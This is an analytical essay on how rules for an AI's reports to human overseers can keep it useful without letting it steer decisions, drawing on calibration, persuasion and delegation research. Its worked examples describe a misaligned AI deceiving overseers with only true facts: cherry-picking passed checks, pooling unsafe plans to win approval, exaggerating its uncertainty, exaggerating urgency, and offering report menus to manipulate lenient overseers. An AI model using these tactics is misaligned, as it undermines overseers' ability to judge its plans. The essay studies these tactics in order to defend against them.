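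Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps expected U-calibration error over T days to the order of √T. Average daily regret therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so after 10,000 days it is about a tenth of what it was after 100. The best general guarantee for a forecaster who knows which scoring rule matters has the same rate, so not knowing the user adds little regret in this setting.

Doing well on one score, such as the Brier score, doesn't guarantee low regret for every user. Ordinary calibration is enough for that guarantee. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. But calibration is more than users need, and it takes longer to achieve. Over T forecasts, no method can keep the usual measure of calibration error below the order of T^0.528 in the worst case.

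Some users choose between two options and switch at a threshold, like an overseer who approves a plan when the forecast reaches 0.5 or 0.7. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no events, no user's regret is more than twice the largest regret among these threshold users. A forecaster that keeps regret low at every threshold therefore keeps it low for all users. The problem is harder with more than two outcomes, and forecasts that are well calibrated for each outcome separately can still leave some user with high regret.

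A low U-calibration error protects overseers from misleading forecasts, but the AI may still disclose little, because its forecasts only have to be about as useful as a constant one. For example, an AI could express the rule that labels three in seven unsafe plans "safe" as forecasts, giving 60 plans in every 100 a 50% chance of being safe and the other 40 no chance. Half of the 60 are safe and none of the 40 are, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. No overseer would have done better with a constant forecast of 30%, yet these are exactly the messages that a self-interested AI would choose for the overseer who approves at 0.5.

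Some users could also do better with a forecaster built for them. The obvious method is to announce the share of past days on which it rained. This fails some threshold users, because that share could stay close to their threshold and repeatedly lead them to the wrong decision. The U-calibration algorithm avoids this by adding random noise to the past average. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise causes more regret than necessary for users whose losses change smoothly with the forecast, as with squared error. Their regret would grow only as the logarithm of T with the plain past average, but it can grow as √T with the earlier algorithms.

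The proof for yes-or-no events considers a place where it never rains. In a run of 10,000 days, the original algorithm has almost a 50% chance of announcing on the second day that rain is certain, and the chance is still about 12% on day 101. On average, it makes about 28 such announcements over those 100 days, and in longer runs the number grows in proportion to the square root of the run's length. A user with squared-error losses would have good reason to ignore the public forecast and keep her own average.

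Frongillo and colleagues then remove most of this disadvantage with a new algorithm. It adds noise that shrinks roughly as 1/√t on day t, so the total squared error from the noise grows only logarithmically, but enough noise remains to protect threshold users. The algorithm achieves logarithmic regret for every bounded, smooth loss and, up to logarithmic factors, √T regret for every other bounded loss. Users with smooth losses no longer need their own forecaster to get the faster rate.

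These guarantees apply to forecasters that follow a given algorithm. A developer who instead trained an AI by scoring its U-calibration error could teach it to misreport. Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes reduce this error by exaggerating its uncertainty. In some cases, an honest forecaster's error grows as √T while a strategic forecaster's error is close to zero.

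Qiao and Zhao also prove that the problem is partly unavoidable. If a measure gives a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for every toss of a fair coin, and also limits every user's regret, then in some cases honest forecasts have an error of order T and dishonest ones at most √T. This happens because a tiny change in a forecast can cross a threshold and flip a user's decision. The problem largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random variation, and for such cases Qiao and Zhao construct a measure under which honesty is close to the best strategy.

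### When the report has room for one fact

A forecast of rain helps only with decisions that depend on rain. An overseer's decisions may depend on different facts, and a short report can't contain them all. The following calculation illustrates what a fixed choice of facts could cost her. It is not a published result, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The overseer faces one of k yes-or-no decisions, all equally likely, and she knows which one it is.
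- Each decision depends on a different fact. Each fact is equally likely to favour yes or no, independently of the others.
- The report states one fact, and states it truthfully.
- She can't tell the AI which fact she needs.

An honest adaptive AI works out which decision she faces and reports the fact that settles it, so she is always right. If the AI reports the same fact every time, it covers her decision with probability 1/k and otherwise leaves her guessing. She is right with probability

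1/k + (1 − 1/k)/2 = 1/2 + 1/(2k).

Now suppose the adaptive AI is misaligned with probability m, and that a misaligned AI always reports an irrelevant fact, so that she is right half the time. Her overall accuracy is then 1 − m/2, which is higher than with the fixed choice as long as m is below 1 − 1/k.

| Possible decisions | Honest adaptive AI | Same fact every time | Adaptation is better if the chance of misalignment is below |
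|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 55% | 90% |

With ten possible decisions, a fixed choice is so unhelpful that the overseer should prefer an adaptive AI even if it is probably misaligned. But the example favors adaptation, partly because it assumes that a misaligned AI can only be useless. If the AI can also lie, and the overseer believes it, she could be wrong every time it is misaligned. Adaptation would then be better only if the probability of misalignment, m, were below 1/2 − 1/(2k), where k is the number of possible decisions. This threshold is 25% for two decisions and 45% for ten.

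The example also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A misaligned AI would have the most reason to withhold facts about dangerous plans. If the mistakes it caused were ten times as harmful as ordinary ones, the 90% in the last row would fall to 9%.

The fixed report could also do better. If one decision came up 80% of the time, the AI could always report the fact for that decision, and the overseer would be right 90% of the time. If the report had room for five of the ten facts, she would be right 75% of the time, and with room for all ten she would have full disclosure. Even a one-word report of whether most of the ten facts favour yes (chosen at random when they are evenly split) would make her right about 62% of the time instead of 55%.

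### Adapting to the case instead of the reader

A fixed rule can report different facts for different plans, as long as the choice depends on the plan and not on the overseer. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* estimates how much this flexibility helps, using data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area.

The data include each home's market value and 43 other characteristics, such as its size and heating system. An algorithm shows a simulated reader some of the 43, and the reader estimates the rest and the market value. The table gives the reader's average error, scaled so that it is 1 if the reader sees nothing.

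| Characteristics shown | Same ones for every home | Chosen separately for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

One characteristic chosen well for each home is about as useful to this reader as the same ten shown for every home. Ten chosen well for each home are more useful than all 43. An algorithm that may stop early does better still, showing a median of 25 characteristics per home and reducing the error to 0.13.

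This is consistent with the result that full disclosure is best for an ideal overseer. The algorithm also knows the market value and hides it, so showing all 43 characteristics isn't full disclosure. The simulated reader isn't ideal either, because she ignores why the algorithm chose each characteristic. The algorithm can therefore look for facts that will bring her estimate close to the true value and leave out facts that would pull it away.

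An algorithm with other aims could use the same method to lead her to a false estimate with only true facts. The paper assumes that designer and reader want the same thing, and it acknowledges that a misaligned designer could deceive by failing to highlight the most relevant information. So part of the gain in the table comes from the freedom that fixing the rule early is meant to control. A rule of this kind would have to specify how the AI picks facts as well as how many it picks.

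A simpler version leaves less room for abuse. Suppose a plan goes through 1,000 independent safety checks, each with a 10% chance of failure, and the report can list 50 results. A report that always lists the same 50 checks will include about five of the roughly 100 failures, while one that lists failures first will include 50. By the paper's formulas for large numbers of features, listing the failures reduces the reader's squared error by about 42% if she takes the results at face value, and by about 47% if she also draws the right conclusions from what the report leaves out. "List failures first" is a fixed rule that an auditor could check, and it works against an AI that wants approval.

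A reader who knows the rule can learn even more from which facts the AI states. In the example with two possible decisions, suppose the AI states the first fact when both facts favour the same answer, and the second fact when they favour different answers. The reader can then work out both facts from the one she sees, so her accuracy rises from 75% to 100% without tailoring.

However, the paper gives examples showing that a code like this can perform arbitrarily badly for readers who don't understand how the facts were selected. It also proves that finding the best such rule is computationally intractable in general, even when the report has room for only one feature. On the housing data, a simulated reader who tried to interpret the algorithm's choices did slightly worse than one who ignored them (0.44 against 0.39 with one characteristic), probably because her statistical model of the market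 was wrong. These results favour simple rules that still work when the reader takes the facts at face value.

### What people do with an AI's predictions

Real readers can also misjudge an AI's information or stop looking for their own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested how much of an AI's prediction to show people. Participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

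In the first stage (July 2024), 1,501 people saw the exact probability for every statement. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the probability x. If V is convex, people do best on average when they see the exact probability, for the same reason that a sender with a convex payoff reveals everything.

The estimated V was approximately convex. By this estimate, participants who knew only that 65% of all statements were true would be right 67% of the time. Sorting the statements into three groups and showing the average for each group (24%, 57% or 81%) would raise this to 73%, and showing exact probabilities would add only another 0.3 percentage points.

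The researchers tested these predictions on new participants in September 2024. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

| What the AI did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Showed no predictions | 68.9% |
| Showed exact probabilities | 72.3% |
| Showed one of three levels | 72.5% |
| Decided the confident cases and showed no predictions for the rest | 74.7% |
| Decided the confident cases and showed exact probabilities for the rest | 74.9% |

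Showing the predictions helped, and there was no significant difference between showing them as three levels and showing exact probabilities. A fixed rule with only three messages therefore lost almost no usefulness in this task.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined whether the AI could do better by tailoring its policy to different people. Participants' effort, answers to comprehension questions and accuracy on the first few statements predicted how well they used the AI. But tailoring the policy to these differences barely improved its predicted accuracy. One reason is that a policy that is best for the average person can't be far from best for people who are only somewhat different. This is the most direct evidence that a ban on tailoring can sacrifice little usefulness. But everyone in the experiment was making the same kind of decision, so it can't show how much an honest AI could help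 by working out which decision someone faces.

People with full disclosure were less accurate than they could have been. When they saw a probability of 81%, they were right 78% of the time, but always answering "true" would have made them right 81% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, but this had only a small effect on accuracy.

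In other settings, people might do better with less information. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced people's effort by nearly 40% and a less precise AI led to better decisions. If effort falls that sharply, the best policy may be to show the AI's most confident predictions and blur the rest. If people instead give too little weight to extreme predictions in particular, it may be better to blur those. A designer could also exaggerate the probabilities to offset people's reluctance to follow them, but people might learn to discount the exaggeration.

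Information that the person and the AI share is another source of error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI predictions sometimes worsened radiologists' diagnoses because the radiologists imperfectly combined the AI's information with their own. It also notes that the method used by Agarwal and colleagues relies on an assumption that typically fails when the person's information overlaps with the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, the overlap was small.

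An overseer could count the same evidence twice if she and the AI read the same test log. Suppose the log raises her belief that a plan is safe from 0.3 to 0.5. The AI has no other information, so it also reports 0.5. If she treats its report as independent evidence, she applies the same update again and ends up at 0.7. If her threshold for approval is 0.7, she would then approve a plan that is only 50% likely to be safe, which she would have rejected if the AI had stayed silent. More disclosure would help here, because she could avoid the double counting if the AI also told her which log it had used.

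The most accurate policies in the experiment gave people no role in cases where the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best combination of human and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That is a reason to automate fact-checking when the AI has no stake in the answer, but a much weaker reason to automate when the overseer's job is to catch an AI with a stake in getting its plans approved, since the cases where the AI is confident may be the ones she most needs to see.

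### When the readers have information too

Full disclosure can also fail when several perfectly rational readers want different things. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models a firm whose AI assistant knows the overall forecast for a project. Two regional managers each know whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and each privately prefers a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The assistant announces something about the forecast, and the managers send reports, which the assistant passes on unchanged. Each manager then chooses an action.

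Manager i's loss is

(1 − γ)(aᵢ − Dᵢ)² + γ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

where aᵢ is her action, Dᵢ is the action she would most like to take, aⱼ is the other manager's action and γ is the importance of coordination. She therefore has a reason to influence what the other manager does. If the announced forecast is high enough, a manager who wants a moderate response gains by claiming to want a stronger one, because the claim shifts the other manager's action in her favour. Her report about her own preferences then becomes less informative, although she may still report local conditions honestly.

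When coordination matters little, the firm can do better with a less precise announcement, with the assistant giving the same message for a range of forecasts around the point where exaggeration would become worthwhile. The managers then know less about the project but reveal more about themselves. When coordination matters a lot, the firm prefers to announce the exact forecast and hear only about local conditions, because managers who knew each other's preferences would make costly efforts to accommodate one another.

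The vaguer announcement is designed for the firm, and it can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked to each other without any project information. If the firm needs their consent, the announcement may have to be vaguer still. The firm could also have managers report local conditions before the assistant reveals the project information, because in some cases they will report honestly only in that order. Similarly, an overseer with her own evidence could record it before she reads the AI's report.

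To choose which range of forecasts to blur, the firm has to know how biased the managers are and how much they need to coordinate. Someone who fixes the rule early might know neither, but can still commit to announcing the exact forecast. In Sinchaisri and Wang's numerical comparisons, full disclosure at the start captured most of the available gains when the managers agreed with the firm about the direction of change, but a more elaborate design helped more when the managers and the firm might want to move in opposite directions.

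## Can the rule leave room for context without letting the AI steer?

An AI that reports the same fact to every overseer will often report one that an overseer doesn't need. In the example with ten possible decisions, the overseer was right 55% of the time with such an AI and 100% of the time with an honest AI that knew what she was deciding. A rule could take some of this context into account. The overseer could ask for what she needs, the rule could require certain facts and let the AI add others, or the rule could let the AI choose freely within limits.

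### Letting the overseer ask

The overseer knows which decision she faces, so she can supply the context by asking questions, and the rule can require the AI to answer them fully. The AI's answers then depend on her questions, but anyone who asks the same question about the same plan gets the same answer.

In the ten-decision example, the overseer is always right because she asks for the fact that settles her decision. This works only if she knows which fact to ask for. Suppose a share q of her decisions depend on something nobody thought of. She has to guess on those, so she is right with probability 1 − q/2. If q is 1/5, that is 90%, which restores most of the lost usefulness. If q is 1, she is right 50% of the time, the same as with no report. New kinds of failure are the hardest to ask about, and they may also be the most dangerous to miss.

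A question also tells the AI what she is deciding. This does no harm if the AI sends her the full answer and nothing else, but the AI may have to judge what counts as full. If she asks whether a plan passed its security review, "yes" is true even if the reviewers skipped a module. If the AI may also volunteer a fact, it can now choose one to sway the decision she is making. Before she asked, it had only a one in ten chance of picking the right decision. She could ask three questions when only one matters, which would cut the AI's chance of guessing the right one to one in three, but she would have to read three answers.

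### Choosing from a menu of reports

The overseer could also tell the AI how sure she needs to be before she approves a plan, and get a report to match. This need not help the AI steer her. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that in some settings a sender gains nothing by offering a menu of reports instead of one public rule.

The three overseers from the earlier example approve at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The AI would like to give them "safe" pools of 75, 60 and 43 plans respectively, each containing the same 30 safe plans. If each overseer can choose any of the three reports, they all choose the one with 43, because it contains the fewest unsafe plans. The AI then gets 43% approval from each of them, the same as with its best single rule.

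A cleverer menu wouldn't help the AI. Suppose an overseer with threshold t scores 1 − t for approving a safe plan, −t for approving an unsafe one and 0 for rejecting either. If she approves a share A of all plans, and the safe plans among them make up a share S of all plans, she scores

S − At.

For any one report and way of using it, this score is a straight line in t. Each overseer picks the available line that is highest at her t, so the graph of best scores against t is convex. Kolotilin and colleagues show that every convex graph between the no-disclosure and full-disclosure graphs can be produced by some public rule. The slope of the graph is −A, so a public rule that produces the same graph also gets the AI the same approvals.

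The theorem assumes that:

- The overseer has only two options.
- Both sides' payoffs are linear in the state, or in some transformation of it. This is always true for the overseer if there are only two states, such as safe and unsafe.
- Her private threshold is independent of the state, and she and the AI share a prior.

The overseer must also choose the report in her own interest. If the overseer with a threshold of 0.5 tells the AI her threshold and accepts the report it picks, she gets the pool of 60, which is worthless to her.

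A related result suggests that the overseer may not need to ask her question. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) considers a menu of tests that each reveal whether the state is above some cut-off. Suppose plans have safety scores, and an overseer deciding whether to approve one may ask whether its score is at least 40, at least 60 or at least 80. She would make the same decision if the AI told everyone which of the four bands the score was in, and she could then keep her cut-off private.

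A menu can help the AI when the overseer has three options, such as rejecting a plan, allowing a trial or approving it. Kolotilin and colleagues give an example in a supplement to the 2017 article, shown here with illustrative numbers. Safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A lenient overseer wants a trial if the expected score is at least 30 and approval if it is at least 60. A strict one has cut-offs of 40 and 75. The AI cares only about approvals, and strict overseers are so common that its best single rule is the one tailored to them. That rule groups together all plans that score 50 or more. Their average score is 75, so both overseers approve that half of all plans.

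The AI could instead offer two reports. Report A identifies the plans that score between 30 and 40, but its top group starts at 46. Report B starts its top group at 50 and lists the plans from 46 to 50 separately, but doesn't distinguish between lower scores. The lenient overseer chooses A, because knowing which plans between 30 and 40 deserve a trial helps her slightly more than approving a few plans she would rather have tried first harms her. The strict overseer is indifferent and, if ties go the AI's way, chooses B. She still approves 50% of plans, but the lenient overseer now approves 54%. No single public rule could produce both approval rates. The AI has used information about which plans to try to get the lenient overseer to accept a worse report about which plans to approve.

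### A compulsory minimum

A rule could instead list facts that every report must include and let the AI add any other true facts it likes. An honest AI could then mention whatever the list had missed, but a misaligned one could choose additions that favour its plan.

Suppose the AI must report the result of a safety test. Of every 100 plans, all 30 safe ones pass and so do 40 of the 70 unsafe ones. Only 43% of the plans that pass are safe, so the 0.5 overseer rejects every plan and is right about 70 of the 100. The AI has also run five other checks, whose results it may report or leave out. A safe plan passes each check 80% of the time and an unsafe plan 40% of the time, independently of the other checks.

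When a plan has passed the required test, the AI also reports one check that the plan passed. If the overseer takes this result at face value, the odds that the plan is safe double from 30:40 to 60:40, and she approves it. But about 92% of unsafe plans pass at least one of the five checks, so the AI can nearly always find a pass to report. She approves about 30 safe plans and 37 unsafe ones. The AI has told her nothing false, but she makes fewer correct decisions than she would with the required test alone.

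| What the AI adds to the required test | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| A pass that it picks after seeing all five results, which she takes at face value | 63 |
| The same pass, if she allows for how the AI picked it | 70 |
| The result of one check that someone picked before seeing any results | 78 |
| All five results | 89 |

The minimum protects her fully only when it covers all five checks, because the AI then can't choose which results to report. A shorter requirement might be enough if she knows that the AI wants approval. The rule could require only a list of the checks, without their results, and she could count every missing result as a failure. The AI would then do best to report every pass. Neither version covers a check that nobody thought to list.

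A minimum can also apply to the quality of the evidence. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) includes a model in which the sender can use any test up to some maximum accuracy and the receiver approves only if the test meets a minimum standard. Each test is equally accurate for both states. In the approval example, a positive result persuades the 0.5 overseer if the test is at least 70% accurate. But if 70% is the minimum, an AI that can run a 90% accurate test has a reason to run a 70% accurate one instead. It gets 42 approvals per 100 plans with the weaker test and 34 with the better one, while the overseer makes 70 correct decisions instead of 90.

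She could raise the minimum to 90%, but then an AI whose best test is 80% accurate would never win approval. She would have to ignore its positive results even though they would make her 63% sure that a plan was safe. A high minimum therefore works only if she can stick to it when she would rather approve the plan.

### How much freedom to allow

Economists call the problem of how much freedom to give an informed but biased agent "delegation". Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977. The person in charge, the principal, chooses which decisions to permit, and the agent picks one after learning the state. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, report his result that permitting a single interval of decisions is best when the state is uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic and the agent's bias is constant.

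For example, suppose the right length for an AI's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to L pages. The AI knows the right length but always wants b pages more, perhaps because extra pages give it room for more arguments. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the actual length and the right one.

The best cap equals the average right length in the cases where the cap limits the AI. This follows from a condition that Ball and Gao give for a wider class of problems. Here, the best cap is L − b pages. If L is 10 and b is 3, for example, a cap of 7 pages limits the AI whenever the right length is above 4, and the average of the lengths from 4 to 10 is 7.

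| Right length (pages) | Extra pages the AI wants | Best cap | Loss if length is always L/2 | Loss with no cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 3 | 7 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| 0 to 20 | 3 | 17 | 33.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

A larger bias calls for a lower cap. Once the bias reaches half of L, the AI always writes up to the cap, and the overseer would do just as well to fix the length herself. Doubling the range of possible lengths makes the AI's information more valuable, so the same bias of 3 pages justifies a cap of 17 instead of 7. If the AI preferred reports that were too short, the same reasoning would call for a minimum length instead.

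These caps depend on knowing the bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single cap for all agents is still best if the principal's utility is concave enough, meaning roughly that large errors are much worse for her than small ones. Otherwise, she does better by offering agents a choice of terms. More generally, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that a permitted range without gaps is best if the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

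The best range may have a gap if the AI has to work to find out how much there is to report. In the first row of the table, an AI that hadn't looked into the plan would expect the right length to be 5 pages and so would write 6. Ball and Gao show that, when the bias is small, it can be best to forbid decisions close to the one an uninformed agent would make, because the agent then gains more from learning the facts. But the ban does harm when 6 pages is the right length. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) presents a model in which the principal never gains from restricting the agent's options, because the benefit of the agent learning more never exceeds the loss from sometimes ruling out the best action.

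### When the AI may interrupt

The cost of an interruption is the attention it takes from the overseer's other work. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyse a similar problem about saving. A person decides how far to restrict her own future choices before she knows how urgently she will need money. She expects to be tempted to spend too much when the time comes. In advance, she wants to maximise

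θU(c) + W(k),

where c is what she spends first, k is what she keeps for later, U and W are the values she gets from each, and θ is the urgency of her need. When she actually chooses, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1. This has the same effect as exaggerating the urgency by a factor of 1/β.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. If the distribution of urgency meets a certain condition, the best rule needs no other restriction, and the saver can choose freely above that minimum. For an AI, c could be the hours of the overseer's week that it takes up and k the hours it leaves her. The rule would then protect a minimum number of her hours and let the AI decide how much of the remaining time to use.

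With only two levels of urgency, leaving room for context is sometimes worth nothing. For example, if an urgent matter is twice as urgent as a routine one, and the AI exaggerates urgency by a factor of two or more, the rule should give the AI the same amount of time for both.

A fixed cap on interruptions takes effect in the most urgent cases, so it could block a warning about an emergency. Amador and colleagues note that if outsiders could observe and verify the need, a contract could specify the right response to each case and remove the temptation. A rule could therefore exempt emergencies that someone can confirm afterwards, such as a server failure, and keep the cap for matters of judgement.

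Frankel (2014) shows in *Aligned Delegation* that budgets, quotas and rankings can be the best rules for a series of decisions when the principal doesn't know the agent's preferences and wants to guard against the worst case. Under these rules, every type of agent in his model behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. Suppose an AI has 20 matters it could raise in a week and a quota of 5 interruptions. If it overstates the importance of all 20 equally, it still does best to use its quota on the 5 most important. But an AI that wants to hide a particular problem can use its quota on other things.

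### Which topics the AI may raise

Letting the AI choose topics is riskier than letting it choose the length of a report, because limiting the number of topics doesn't control which ones it raises. But letting it choose topics can also bring out facts nobody thought to ask about.

Suppose the overseer asks questions as before, and the answers settle four decisions in five. The rest depend on a fact she hasn't thought of. If the AI may only answer questions, she guesses on those decisions and gets half of them right, so she is right 90% of the time overall. Now suppose the AI may add one topic of its own. An honest AI adds the missing fact, and she is always right. A misaligned AI adds a true but misleading fact, and she gets all of those decisions wrong. If the chance of misalignment is m, she is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2(1 − m), which is 98% when m is 10%. She gains from the extra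 topic as long as m is below 50%. If the mistakes a misaligned AI led her into were ten times as harmful as ordinary ones, m would have to be below 5%.

A developer could reduce the danger by separating the component that chooses what is relevant from the one that reports. The first would be given the decision the overseer faced but not the plan's results. It would name the relevant topics, and the second would report all the information it had on them. In the example with five checks, picking one before seeing any results gave the overseer 78 correct decisions instead of 63, because the check was no longer chosen for having passed. The first component might still predict the results from the type of plan and choose topics accordingly.

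No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a reporting AI built in this way. *Friend or Foe* has a similar division of labour, with a designer choosing what the AI sees, but that AI doesn't report to an overseer. The algorithm that highlighted facts about homes doesn't qualify either, because it already knew each home's value when it chose which facts to highlight. A component that can't see the results can't use them to pick misleading facts, but it would also miss a strange reading in a test nobody thought to ask about.
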